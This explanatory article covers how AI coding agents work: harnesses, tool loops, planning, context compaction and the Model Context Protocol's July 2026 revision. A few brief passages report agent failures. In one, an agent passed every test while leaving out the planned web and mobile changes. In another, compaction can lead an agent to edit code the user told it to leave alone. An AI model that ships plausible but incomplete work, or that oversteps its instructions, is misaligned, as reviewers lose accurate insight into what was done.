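# Agentic coding and the risks of AI-written software: self-correction, tool protocols and code review

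## What coding agents are and how a change reaches a codebase

A coding agent is an AI system that takes a written task, such as a bug report or feature request, and edits a program's source code to carry it out. It reads the existing files, changes them, runs commands to test the changes, and can submit the result to the program's maintainers. Well-known examples are Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Devin. In a 2026 survey of more than 15,000 developers, 68 percent used a coding agent every day at work (cited in Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, 2026).

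### The parts of an agent

A coding agent consists of a language model and a harness, the ordinary software around the model. The model is a program trained on very large amounts of text and code that takes in text and produces more text. It can write a corrected function on its own, but it needs the harness to open a file, save the correction or find out whether the correction works. The harness passes on instructions, carries out actions and enforces permissions, for example by blocking attempts to delete files outside the project.

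The model and the harness communicate through tool calls, which are structured requests from the model that name an action and its details, such as reading a particular file or running the tests. The harness carries out the request and returns the result as text. Sun and colleagues describe the usual setup as having some tools that only read and edit code and a more general one that runs any command-line program. Much of what agents can do depends on the general tool, because compilers, test runners and search programs all work from the command line.

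A coding agent is a language model run in a loop with tools that let it read, edit and execute code to carry out a stated task. Unlike a chatbot that answers once and stops, it picks a next action after every result. Each result is added to the context, which is all the text available to the model at a given step: its instructions, the files it has opened, and the output of earlier tool calls. If the agent has never opened a file, the model can only guess at its contents.

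### How a person fixes a bug

The process for getting an edit into a working product predates coding agents. Programmers created it to keep one another's mistakes out of shared code. Agents' changes now go through it too, but it is easiest to understand when a person makes the change.

Suppose a public library has a website where members renew their loans. A member complains that she can't renew a book on the day it is due, although the library's rules allow it. The team that maintains the site keeps its code in a repository, which stores the project's files and a history of changes, so the team can see who changed what and restore an earlier version. Many teams keep their repositories on GitHub, the largest site for hosting them.

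A developer copies the repository to her own machine and finds the line that decides whether a loan is renewable. It demands that today's date come before the due date. Before touching it she writes a unit test, a few lines of code that run one small piece of the program and compare the outcome with the right answer. Her test tries to renew a book on its due date and expects success. It fails, which confirms that she has found the fault. Then she corrects the line:

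```
- if today < loan.due_date:
+ if today <= loan.due_date:
```

This is a diff, which lists the lines a change removes, marked with a minus, and the lines it adds, marked with a plus. Her new test now passes. She also runs the project's older tests, because a fix in one place often breaks something in another. Tests that catch when something that used to work has broken are called regression tests, and hers becomes one once it joins the project's collection. If someone puts the strict comparison back next year, her test will fail again.

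She saves the change as a commit, a recorded step in the project's history with a short message about its purpose. The commit is still on a branch, a separate line of work that the library's members never see. To move it into the main version, she opens a pull request, a proposal to merge the change, with the discussion and approvals attached. This starts continuous integration, in which a server automatically builds the program from scratch and runs all the tests, exposing changes that work only on their author's computer.

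Meanwhile a colleague does the code review. He reads the diff and asks which clock "today" comes from, since the server may be in a different time zone from the library. No test covers that. She checks, he approves, and the team merges the change into the main version. The member who complained still cannot renew the book until the next release, when the team puts a new version into use, probably with a dozen other changes.

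### Passing, correct and secure

Suppose the developer had been in a hurry and deleted the date check altogether. Her new test would pass. If nobody had written a test for overdue books, all the other tests would pass too, and members could keep renewing books that were months late. A change that passes the available tests, whether or not it is correct, is usually called a plausible patch. Correct code does what it should in every situation that can arise, but tests cover only the situations that somebody thought to write down.

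The same gap exists in how researchers score coding agents. SWE-bench, long the standard benchmark, gives a model a real codebase and a real bug report, and counts the task as solved if the model's change passes the project's own tests. The score therefore measures how often a model produces a plausible patch. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, models went from low single-digit scores to saturating the benchmark, meaning scoring about as high as it allows, in two years.

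A defect, or bug, is any fault that makes a program behave differently from what its makers intended. A security vulnerability is a weakness that lets someone do what the system ought to prevent, such as reading private records. If the library's renewal page looked up a loan by its number without checking whose loan it was, any member could see or change other people's loans. The fix is a single check that the logged-in member owns the loan. But honest members would never run into the problem, and tests that use the page as intended would pass. Security specialists classify such weaknesses using the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a standard catalogue that gives each type a number. For example, CWE-89 is SQL injection, where text that a user typed runs as a database command.

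For this reason, studies of AI-written code often test function and security separately. In Sun and colleagues' experiments on web applications, functional tests check that each application does its job, and a second set of tests runs pre-written attacks and looks for effects such as leaked records. A successful attack proves that the vulnerability exists, but a failed one is only weak evidence of security, since a different input might have worked or the code might have a type of weakness that none of the attacks covers.

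### From autocomplete to unattended agents

AI first helped developers type code and has since taken on later steps in this process. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) sorts the tools into three generations. Autocomplete tools suggest the next few words or lines as the developer types. "Sync" agents write and edit code in real time, with the developer alongside. "Async" agents take an assigned task and work on it unattended.

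An earlier paper, *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2025), draws the boundaries slightly differently, with a middle stage of assistants that generate code in a single shot from a prompt. Autocomplete suggests a line, which the developer accepts or ignores. An assistant writes a function or a file from the developer's stated intent, and the developer revises the output. An agent builds a whole feature, with the developer setting goals and permissions at the start and reviewing the change at the end. The main risk the paper identifies grows with each stage, from a minor distraction with autocomplete, to invented code with assistants, to unintended changes in the repository or the systems it runs on with agents.

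Anthropic says its staff spent 2023 to 2025 copying snippets from chatbots into their text editors. Agents that could edit whole files came next, and current agents run code themselves and hand hours of work to other agents. Anthropic released Claude Code in February 2025, and OpenAI released its Codex agent in May, according to the dates compiled in *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026). The paper describes an agent that takes a feature description in plain language, writes the code, writes and runs tests, fixes the bugs they expose, and prepares a pull request.

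Unattended work became practical because models could complete longer tasks. Anthropic reports that in March 2024 its Claude Opus 3 model could complete software tasks that take a person about four minutes. Claude Sonnet 3.7 reached an hour and a half a year later, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours a year after that. These figures come from METR, an independent evaluator, and give the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. Claude Opus 4.6 therefore fails about half its attempts at 12-hour tasks, and a person or an automated check has to identify the failures.

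An unattended agent usually delivers its work as an agentic pull request, which is one that the agent wrote wholly or mostly by itself. Li and colleagues gathered 456,535 of them from five agents up to June 2025, using traces such as a branch name that starts with "codex/" or a line that credits Claude as co-author. This method misses work that leaves no such trace. By September 2026, agents were opening more than 40 percent of all pull requests on GitHub, according to company figures reported in *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests* (Rojas, 2026).

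AI coding tools have increased coding activity more than they have increased the amount of software released. Demirer and colleagues followed over 100,000 GitHub developers through six stages: writing lines, organising them into files, committing, submitting pull requests, merging and releasing. Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity* reports that autocomplete raised coding activity by 40 percent, sync agents brought the cumulative gain to 140 percent, and async agents brought it to 180 percent. Yet the number of projects rose by only 50 percent and the number of releases by 30 percent. The researchers did not estimate async agents' effect on releases, because these agents cannot release software directly, so the 30 percent is probably best compared with the 140 percent.

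Demirer and colleagues attribute the shortfall to the human steps later in the process. They estimate an elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort of 0.25, which means roughly that when AI work becomes 1 percent cheaper relative to human work, the ratio of AI work to human work rises by only a quarter of a percent. An elasticity of zero would mean that the two are always used in fixed proportions. The estimate is close to that, so extra AI output is worth little until people can test, review and finish it.

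### How much production code AI writes

Anthropic and Google have both published figures for their own code, and the figures count different things.

Anthropic states that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code merged into its codebase in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. The company counts lines merged to production that it can attribute to Claude. It considers the figure conservative because its attribution system misses some lines and because the rest includes automatically generated code that no person typed either. Its leaders have also cited 90 percent or more, but that estimate includes scripts and experimental code.

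The measured AI share can depend heavily on which code is counted. Before the 80 percent figure came out, Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* estimated that AI wrote roughly 50 percent of merged lines, but probably closer to 90 percent of all code that was at all useful, including scripts that run once. Both estimates can be true at the same time. For example, an engineer might produce 1,000 lines in a week, with 200 going into the product and 800 into throwaway scripts. If AI wrote half of the merged lines and all of the scripts, its share would be 50 percent of merged code (100 of 200 lines) and 90 percent of all code (900 of 1,000).

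Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said on 22 April 2026 that AI generated 75 percent of the company's new code, up from 50 percent the previous autumn. Engineers approve this code, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026). Google has not explained publicly whether the figure counts lines, commits or accepted suggestions. Sun and colleagues describe the 75 percent as "agent-generated", but Google's claim was about AI-generated code, a wider category that could include plain autocomplete.

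Neither company is typical, and nobody has measured the share across the industry. The closest figure in EconoTimes comes from a survey by Sonar, which makes code-checking tools. Its 1,149 respondents estimated that AI had generated or significantly assisted 42 percent of the code they contributed in 2025. The figure is self-reported, and "significantly assisted" is a broad category.

### The checks a change can pass through

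An agent's change can meet more checks than the library fix did. Any of them can produce a false acceptance, in which a test, a model or a person passes a faulty change as correct. Few projects use them all, and some run side by side, but the usual order is roughly this:

1. Permissions in the harness, and the choice of outside tools to connect, limit what the agent can read and do while it works on the task.
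2. The agent inspects or runs its own code and revises it.
3. The project's tests run, often once in the agent's workspace and again in continuous integration.
4. Another AI model reads the diff and reports problems. Anthropic does this with proposed changes to its own codebase before they merge.
5. Security scanners and attack tests search for vulnerabilities.
6. A person reviews the pull request and approves it, or a rule lets it through without one.
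7. After the merge, monitoring, bug reports and later maintenance work turn up faults that got past everything else.

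## Giving an agent a task: how it plans, uses tools and edits code

An agent does all its searching, planning, editing and testing inside one loop of tool calls and results.

### The agent loop

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes how OpenAI built the loop in Codex. Other coding agents work in much the same way:

1. The harness assembles the context from its standing instructions, the list of available tools and the user's request.
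2. It sends the context to the model, which replies with either a tool call or a message to the user.
3. If the reply is a tool call, the harness carries it out, adds the call and its result to the end of the context, and returns to step 2.
4. If the reply is a message with no tool call, the loop ends and the user can respond.

Before the user's request arrives, Codex's context already includes general instructions for the particular model, the folders the agent may write to, the project's instructions and the current folder. It also defines each tool, including any that the user has connected from outside services. The shell tool, for example, takes a command, a folder to run it in and a time limit.

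The model retains nothing between requests, so Codex resends the whole conversation each time. If the context starts at 10,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and every tool call adds 2,000, the 50th request carries 108,000 tokens, and all 50 together carry 2.95 million. Caching avoids much of the repeated computation, because the servers can reuse earlier work when a request begins with exactly the same text as the last one. According to Bolin, changing the list of tools partway through a session breaks the match and can require a lot of recomputation.

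Some harnesses also stop the loop at a fixed limit. Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Engineering*, compared the source code of eleven harnesses. Gemini CLI, Google's agent, stops after 100 turns by default, while the open-source OpenCode and Pi have no default limit. Claude Code and Codex normally run until the model stops calling tools. The paper's description of Claude Code is based on a copy of the tool's source code that circulated in March 2026, so the current version may differ.

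### One bug fix, step by step

A trace is the record of an agent's tool calls and their results. The trace below is an invented example based on the library's renewal bug. The user's request is "Members can't renew a loan on its due date, although the rules allow it. Fix this and add a test."

1. `search "renew"` returns nine lines in three files, including `loans.py` and `test_loans.py`.
2. `read loans.py` returns the file. The function `can_renew` contains the line `if today < loan.due_date:`.
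3. `read test_loans.py` returns the existing tests. One renews a loan a week early, but none renews a loan on its due date.
4. `edit test_loans.py` adds a test for the due date. The harness confirms the change.
5. `run pytest -k due_date` runs only the new test, which fails. The agent has reproduced the bug.
6. `edit loans.py`, replacing `today < loan.due_date` with `today <= loan.due_date`, returns an error, because the old text appears twice in the file.
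7. `edit loans.py` again, now quoting the line above as well, so that only the place in `can_renew` matches. The harness confirms the change.
8. `run pytest -k due_date` reports that the new test passes.
9. `run pytest` reports that all 212 tests pass.
10. The model writes a message describing the fix. It contains no tool call, so the loop ends.

The other match in step 6 was in the code that emails reminders before a loan is due. If the harness had changed both places, members would also have started getting a reminder on the due date. The human reviewer of this fix asked whose clock is used to determine "today", and nothing in the trace addresses that question.

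### Searching, editing and running commands

Agents find code mainly by searching for words and file names, as in step 1. None of the eleven harnesses that Barbaste and colleagues examined uses embeddings (numerical representations of text) to search code by meaning. Word search is simple and predictable, but the model has to guess a word that the programmers used. If the library's code had called renewals "extensions", the first search would have found nothing useful.

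Claude Code edits a file by exact replacement. The model supplies the old text and the new text, and the edit fails unless the old text appears exactly once. Codex uses a patch format that resembles a diff. OpenCode tries nine ways of matching the old text, including some that ignore differences in spacing or accept similar text. When matching fails in Gemini CLI, a second model call tries to repair the edit. Looser matching can save the extra step needed after a failed edit, but it is more likely to change the wrong lines.

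The shell tool handles most other work. Claude Code can run several read-only calls at once, but it runs edits and shell commands one at a time.

Some apparent rules exist only as text that the model reads. The model may well obey them, but no code enforces them. According to OpenCode's description of its edit tool, for example, an edit will fail if the agent has not read the file first, but Barbaste and colleagues found no code that checks this.

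### How the design developed

The loop comes from ReAct, which Yao and colleagues introduced in 2022. As Rombaut explains in *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a ReAct model alternates between writing out its reasoning, taking an action and reading the result. This showed how a model could use each result to choose its next step. But ReAct was a prompting method, and it did not specify how to define tools or what to do when the context fills up. All eleven harnesses in Barbaste and colleagues' study use some version of the ReAct loop.

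In 2024, Yang and colleagues released SWE-agent, which applied the loop to real code repositories. They gave the model special commands for viewing and editing files, and showed that the design of these commands affects how well the agent performs. Claude Code also gives the model special tools, 43 in all, and instructs it to prefer them to shell commands, partly so that users can follow the work more easily.

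The special commands may matter less now. Mini-SWE-Agent, a later system from the same team, has a shell tool and about 100 lines of code. Its reported score is at least 74 percent on SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked version of the benchmark, compared with 77.6 percent for the much larger OpenHands. The two scores come from different models and dates, so they do not show which harness is better, but a simple loop is enough to do well on the benchmark. Barbaste and colleagues attribute most of the extra code in commercial products to safety, user interfaces and extensions.

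Agentless, which Xia and colleagues released in 2024, removed the loop, so the model never decides what to do next. It uses a model to locate the faulty code, generates many candidate fixes independently (20 by default, according to Rombaut's reading of the code) and picks one by majority vote. Agentless matched or beat the agents of its day on SWE-bench, which showed that many bugs could be fixed without a self-directed agent.

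Current harnesses still use the loop, but several recommend a similar order of work. *From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) reports that SWE-agent, OpenHands and ByteDance's Trae Agent instruct the model to find the relevant code, reproduce the bug, patch it and validate the patch. The model can skip a stage or change the order.

### Plans and task lists

Liu and colleagues tested how much this recommended plan matters. They collected 21,120 SWE-agent traces from four models, using eight versions of the plan. Agents fixed more bugs with the standard plan than with none, and a poor plan was worse than no plan. Repeating the plan every five steps made agents follow it more closely and succeed more often. Adding stages early on sometimes lowered success, even when they were relevant to the task. The models included GPT-5 mini and DeepSeek-V3, which are well behind the current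 best, so these effects may be larger or smaller in newer models.

Agents also write their own plans. Codex has a tool, `update_plan`, that lets the model record its steps and revise them as it works. Claude Code has a similar task list. Each update puts the plan back near the end of the context, so these updates may work like the reminders in Liu and colleagues' experiment, though they did not test this.

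A plan can also be a document for the user to approve. In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent explores the project and proposes a plan without editing the source files. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes a similar system, in which a separate planning agent writes down the goal, the files to change, the steps, the risks and how to verify the result. The planning agent cannot edit the code because it has no editing tools. An earlier version instead switched the main agent into a read-only mode, but the agent sometimes failed to switch back and could not start work.

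### Full contexts and subagents

A long task can produce more text than the model can read at once. *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) describes a loop, common to several major harnesses, that checks the size of the context after each tool result. If the context is too large, the harness replaces the conversation with a shorter version, a step called compaction.

Harnesses differ in when they compact and what they keep. Gemini CLI starts compacting when the history reaches half of the model's limit, and keeps the most recent 30 percent word for word. Claude Code compacts when the context is nearly full, then writes a summary and restores up to five files. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* says that the summary keeps the user's requests and key pieces of code but may lose detailed instructions from early in the conversation. If the library's developer began by telling the agent not to touch the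 email code, the agent might no longer have that instruction after compaction.

Subagents are another way to save space. The main agent gives a subtask to a second agent, which has its own context and might read 40 files but return a single paragraph. In Claude Code, a subagent normally starts without the earlier conversation, so the main agent has to tell it everything relevant. Codex can pass on the full history or only the last few turns. Mistral Vibe, the agent from the French company Mistral, delegates only to a subagent that explores the code without changing it.

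Nine of the eleven harnesses support some form of delegation, but evidence that it improves code is limited. Barbaste and colleagues cite an Anthropic system for research tasks, in which a team of agents scored 90.2 percent higher than a single agent on an internal test. The system used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat. Research divides easily into separate searches, but two agents editing the same program can make conflicting changes. The main agent also receives only the subagent's summary and may build on any mistakes in it.

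### What the user decides

The user first decides how much to specify. Rombaut cites research showing that very detailed bug reports raise agents' success rates on SWE-bench, but some of those reports give away the solution, so the benefit of a clear description alone is uncertain. Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, found that many real requests were too vague to turn into testable tasks. They had an agent rewrite each request to state how to reproduce the problem, what happens now, what should happen and any precise requirements. The rewritten requests averaged 212 words.

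Anthropic advises users to give context and direction but let the agent work out which files to read and which commands to run. In the library example, the agent found `loans.py` with one search, so naming the file would not have helped much. Telling the agent that members can renew until midnight in the library's time zone would have been more useful, because it could not have found that rule in the code.

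Users can also ask to approve a plan before the agent edits anything. *Waypoint* (2026) reports on developers who used either a collaborative planning tool or an agent's built-in planning. They added requirements, such as keeping deleted items for 30 days, and asked for particular tests. Agents carried out 31 of the 33 checkable commitments in the collaborative plans, but only 11 of 18 in the built-in ones. One agent with a built-in plan passed every test for its task but left out the planned web and mobile changes. The samples are small, but the results suggest that approving a plan is most useful if someone later compares it with the finished code.

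Some teams save plans alongside the code. These files usually list the steps, the files involved and how to test the result, according to *An Exploratory Study of Agent Plans for Agentic AI Coding Tools* (2026). It is not yet known whether saving plans leads to better code changes.

The evidence on project instruction files is better. The harness adds these repository files, usually named `AGENTS.md` or `CLAUDE.md`, to the context in every session. More than 60,000 public repositories have one. Gloaguen and colleagues tested four agents on 138 tasks from projects with such files and on 300 older SWE-bench tasks. On the 138 tasks, files written by the projects' developers raised success by an average of 2.4 percent, and files written by agents lowered it by 2 percent. Neither change was statistically significant. Agent-written files raised costs by 20 to 23 percent, and developer-written ones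 by up to 19 percent.

The agents followed the instructions in the files. They used the package manager `uv` 1.6 times per task when a file mentioned it, and almost never otherwise. Following the instructions also led them to read more files and run more tests. Overviews of the repository did not help them reach the relevant code sooner.

Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, found no clear effect on success either. Claude Code passed 53.3 percent of runs without a context file and 55.6 percent with one, while Codex's pass rate fell from 58.8 to 56.9 percent. In the near-misses Khatri inspected, the agents had made design or coding mistakes that the file could not have prevented. The study had at most 17 tasks per agent, and Khatri estimates that reliably detecting a 10-point difference would take 120 to 200 tasks.

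In one of Khatri's projects, the file included a useful warning that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. With the warning, Claude Code ran the full suite an average of 2.4 times per attempt instead of 3.7, and its average time fell from 45 minutes to 34. The comparison covered only five tasks, and Codex showed no such gain. Still, both studies suggest using the file for unusual rules and commands, and leaving out descriptions of code that the agent can read for itself. Anthropic also recommends putting lasting rules in the file so they aren't lost in compaction.

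The size of the task also matters. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues studied 9,428 agentic pull requests to Python projects and found that maintainers generally merged narrow, well-defined changes more often than those that required a broad understanding of the project. A merged change isn't necessarily correct, and people may choose which tasks to give agents partly by how likely the agents are to succeed. Errors also compound in larger tasks. If a task has five independent parts and the agent gets each right 90 percent of the time, it gets all five right only 59 percent of the time. Delegating the parts separately lets someone catch a mistake before the agent builds on it.

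### How failure appears in a trace

A misread requirement can be hard to spot because every command may run without an error. In one of Khatri's tasks, the software needed to renew a login token before it expired, but the agent wrote code that tried again after a request had failed. A reviewer can find this kind of mistake by comparing the original task with the edits and with what the agent's tests check.

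An agent that loses context during compaction may reopen files it has already read or edit something the user told it to leave alone. Agents can also overlook text that is still in the context. Gloaguen and colleagues saw GPT-5.1 mini search for the project's instruction file and read it, sometimes more than once, even though the harness had already given it the contents.

Repeated actions are easier to detect automatically. Gemini CLI stops after five identical tool calls, and OpenCode asks the user what to do after three. Barbaste and colleagues found no such check in Claude Code or Codex. A check for identical calls also misses an agent that changes a detail each time but makes no progress. Studies that Rombaut summarises found that failed traces were 12 to 82 percent longer than successful ones, and that failed attempts could use up to four times as many resources.

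An early stop leaves stages missing. Liu and colleagues show a SWE-agent trace with three steps of reading, one edit and then submission. The agent never reproduced the bug or tested the fix, and the fix was wrong. They measure such departures with a plan compliance score:

plan compliance = (coverage × order × focus)^(1/3)

Coverage is the share of the planned stages that appear in the trace. Order is the share of the planned stages that first appear in the right sequence. Focus falls when the agent adds kinds of work outside the plan. The short trace includes two of the four stages, in the right order, and adds nothing else, so its coverage is 0.5, its order is 0.5 and its focus is 1, for a score of about 0.63.

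A high score does not guarantee a good fix. In another of their examples, the fix also failed, although the agent completed all four stages. The agent tried to reproduce the bug before looking at the code, so its order was 0.75, but its coverage was 1. Its score was about 0.91 if it did no work outside the plan.

The basic loop ends when the model sends a message with no tool call, whether the job is finished or the model has stopped early. Hermes, an open-source harness from Nous Research, adds a check at this point. If the agent has changed code without producing fresh evidence that it works, the harness keeps the loop running and tells the model to verify the change.

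## Connecting outside tools: how the Model Context Protocol works

The tools described so far mostly come with the harness, but much of what a developer needs is elsewhere. The library member's complaint might be in a bug tracker, the loan records in a database, and the rule about time zones in the team's shared documents. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside tools and data. Anthropic introduced it in November 2024, and Claude Code, Codex and many other agents support it.

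### The problem a common protocol solves

Without a shared standard, each application needs a separate connector for each tool it uses, so M applications and N tools need up to M × N connectors. With a shared standard, each application needs one client and each tool needs one server, for a total of M + N programs. Five coding agents and 20 services would then need 25 programs instead of up to 100 connectors.

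Claude's directory lists over 950 MCP servers, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026). Connecting five agents to 950 services would take 4,750 separate connectors without MCP, but 955 programs with it, one for each agent and one for each service. In practice the saving is smaller, because nobody wants every pairing. Some pairings also need individual attention, because much of the protocol is optional and applications support different parts of it.

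### Hosts, clients and servers

The Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) defines the host as the AI application that the user runs. For a coding agent, this is the harness. The host creates a client for each server it connects to, and each client communicates only with its own server. A server is a program that gives access to a service or a set of data, and it can run on the user's machine or remotely. If the library's developer connects her agent to the team's online bug tracker and a test database on her laptop, her harness runs two clients.

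A server can offer tools, resources and prompts. A tool is an operation the model can call, such as searching the bug reports. A resource is data with its own address, such as a file, that the host can read into the context. A prompt is a reusable template for a request, such as "Find the cause of bug report number ...".

The full conversation stays with the host, and each server should receive only the information it needs. For example, a bug tracker gets the number of a report but not the source code, unless the model copies some of the code into a tool call.

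### Finding and calling a tool

Clients and servers exchange messages in JSON-RPC, a simple text format for asking another program to run a named operation. To find out what a server offers, the client sends a `tools/list` request. The bug tracker's reply might look like this (the notes after the double slashes are explanations, not part of the message):

```
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 1,
  "result": {
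    "resultType": "complete",
    "tools": [
      {
        "name": "get_issue",
        "description": "Get one bug report by its number",
        "inputSchema": {                  // what the tool accepts
          "type": "object",
          "properties": { "number": { "type": "integer" } },
          "required": ["number"]
        }
      }
    ],
    "ttlMs": 300000,                      // reusable for five minutes
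    "cacheScope": "private"               // but not for other users
  }
}
```

The harness gives the model the tool's name, description and input schema, usually alongside the built-in tools. If the model chooses `get_issue`, the client sends the server a `tools/call` request. This one follows the format in the Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026), the part of the specification that covers remote servers:

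```
POST /mcp HTTP/1.1
Content-Type: application/json
Accept: application/json, text/event-stream
MCP-Protocol-Version: 2026-07-28
Mcp-Method: tools/call                    // the kind of request
Mcp-Name: get_issue                       // the tool

{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 2,                                // the reply repeats this
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "get_issue",                  // chosen by the model
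    "arguments": { "number": 412 },       // chosen by the model
    "_meta": {                            // added by the client
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/protocolVersion": "2026-07-28",
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientInfo": {
        "name": "ExampleAgent", "version": "1.0"
      },
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientCapabilities": {}
    }
  }
}
```

The server looks up the report and replies:

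```
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 2,
  "result": {
    "resultType": "complete",
    "content": [
      { "type": "text",
        "text": "Issue 412: can't renew a book on its due date" }
    ],
    "isError": false
  }
}
```

The harness adds the text to the context, and the agent loop continues as it would after any other tool call.

The Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) separates two kinds of failure. A request for a tool that doesn't exist produces a protocol error, which the model probably can't fix. If the tool exists but rejects the input, the server returns a normal result with `isError` set to true and an explanation, such as "the date must be in the future". The harness should pass this explanation to the model so that it can correct the call. The specification also recommends that a person always be able to refuse a tool call, but leaves it to each application to provide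 a way.

### What changed in July 2026

The current specification dates from 28 July 2026 and replaces the version of 25 November 2025. The main change is that MCP no longer has sessions.

Under the old version, a client opened a connection by sending an `initialize` request containing its protocol version and capabilities. A remote server could reply with a session ID, which the client then had to include in every later request. Session IDs caused trouble for busy services, which run many copies of a server behind a load balancer, a program that spreads requests among them. Either the balancer had to send all of a client's requests to the same copy, or the copies had to share a store of session data. Cloudflare's *The next generation of MCP* (2026) traces the problem to MCP's origins on local machines, where a lasting connection between two programs works well.

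Now every request carries its own version and capabilities, as in the `_meta` block above, so any copy of the server can answer it. A client can call `server/discover` to get a server's capabilities in advance, but doesn't have to.

Servers that stored data under a session ID need rewriting. In a migration guide, the Agentic AI Foundation, which hosts the protocol, removes the code for creating, finding and cleaning up sessions, and changes the library and the set-up code. Clients and servers will upgrade at different times, and the official TypeScript library lets one server address handle both versions. Its client still uses the old handshake by default, according to the Model Context Protocol's *Supporting protocol revision 2026-07-28*. A developer can set the client to detect the version automatically, which adds one exchange with an older server.

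The new version also removes the ability to resume a streamed reply. If the connection fails partway through, the client has to send the request again under a new ID. This is harmless if the tool only reads a bug report, but if it creates one, the server may already have done so, and the second request could create a duplicate. Developers of such tools need their own way to recognise a repeated request.

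**State in explicit handles.** Some tools still need to remember things between calls. In the specification's shopping basket example, a `create_basket` tool returns an identifier, or handle, such as `bsk_a1b2c3`, and the model includes it in each later call to `add_item`. The Model Context Protocol (2026) release announcement argues that this works better than hidden session data, because the model can see the identifier and pass it from one tool to another. But because the identifier is text in the context, an agent could lose it during compaction. The server also has to check on every call that the user is allowed to use that basket, because knowing an identifier doesn't prove ownership.

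A server may need an answer from the user before it can finish a call, such as confirmation that it should delete three files. It used to send the question over a connection that the client and server both held open. Now it returns a result of type `input_required` that contains the question, and the client repeats the original call with the answer attached. Servers that ask questions need new code for this, but any copy of the server can handle the repeated call.

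Companies often put a gateway in front of their servers to direct traffic, limit its rate or block certain operations. The gateway used to have to read the whole message to find out which tool a client was calling, but the `Mcp-Method` and `Mcp-Name` headers now provide this information outside the message body. Servers that read the body must reject any request whose headers don't match it. Otherwise a client could name a permitted tool in the header and a forbidden one in the body.

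**Cacheable tool lists.** Servers now specify how long a client may reuse a tool list and whether it may share the list between users. They should also return tools in the same order each time, so that the model provider can keep reusing its cached computation. The drawback for existing servers is that a list can no longer vary between connections, although it can still depend on the user's permissions.

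**Tasks** and **Apps** are now official extensions, which are optional features with their own version numbers. With Tasks, a server can answer a slow request with a task identifier, and the client checks back for the result. The November 2025 version of the protocol included an experimental form of Tasks, and anyone who built on it has to migrate. With Apps, a server can supply an interactive page, such as a chart or form, which the host displays in a restricted frame. Existing servers don't need to support Apps.

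**Login and permission.** MCP's rules for remote servers build on OAuth, a standard that lets an application act on someone's account elsewhere without learning the password. An MCP client may deal with many login services, and an attacker can try to make it mistake one for another. Under the revised rules, login services should identify themselves in their replies, and clients must check the name when one is present. A client can still accept a reply without a name, so the protection depends on login services adopting the change. The revision also ties a client's credentials to the service that issued them, and phases out registering a client separately with each login service in favour of a published document that describes the client.

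**Deprecated features.** The Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) deprecates three features, so they still work but new software shouldn't use them. Roots lets a client specify which folders a server should work in, and a tool can take the folder as an ordinary input instead. Logging sends a server's diagnostic messages to the client, and standard logging tools can replace it. Sampling lets a server request text from the host's model. Losing it could be the most expensive change, because server developers who relied on it will need their own contract with a model provider and will have to pay for the tokens, as noze's *MCP 2026-07-28* points out. The new deprecation policy gives them at least twelve months.

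### The context that tool descriptions use

Tool descriptions can take up a lot of context before the agent has done anything. In an example from Anthropic, the descriptions of 58 tools across five servers use about 55,000 tokens, including 26,000 for GitHub's 35 tools. Anthropic has seen descriptions use 134,000 tokens in its own systems. *Tool Attention Is All You Need* (2026) lists a higher figure for GitHub, about 55,000 tokens for the full set of 93 tools, compared with 1,500 for a typical file server.

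Because the harness resends the context with every request, 55,000 tokens of tool descriptions add up to 1.1 million over 20 requests. Caching makes most of those tokens cheaper, but they still take up context that the agent could use for code. A long list of tools also makes it harder for the model to choose the right one. Tzolov (2025) reports in *Smart Tool Selection* that accuracy falls when a model has 30 or more tools with similar names.

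*From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution* (2026) explains that MCP standardises how a client obtains tool descriptions but not how many of them the model sees. A harness can keep the descriptions out of the model's context and give it a search tool that returns only the relevant ones.

PayPal introduced tool search for a catalogue of about 2,000 tools. Before that, tool descriptions took up 140,200 tokens at the start of every session, or 70 percent of a 200,000-token context. *Hybrid Semantic Tool Discovery for Enterprise MCP Gateway* (2026) reports that tool search cut this to 1,300 tokens. Each search then added about 2,500 tokens of descriptions in a spot check, and took the server a little over half a second on average. Tzolov's tests of a similar method found savings of 34 to 64 percent.

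Larger claims need some care. *MCP vs CLI for AI Agents* (2026), a review that relies heavily on vendors' figures, reports a 100-fold to 160-fold reduction for one product, but the same entry gives an average saving of 96 percent, which is a 25-fold reduction.

Another approach is code mode, in which the model writes a short program that calls several tools and returns only the final answer. To find the total of 300 library fines, for example, the program can add them up without putting all 300 records in the context. Rai (2026), in *Beyond Plain MCP*, compared this with ordinary MCP calls on 119 simulated office tasks, using three open models and 42 tools:

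| Model | Success, plain MCP | Success, code mode | Tokens per task, plain MCP | Tokens per task, code mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 85.7% | 99.2% | 26,602 | 4,362 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 86.6% | 89.1% | 16,779 | 5,112 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 36.1% | 55.5% | 74,608 | 7,553 |

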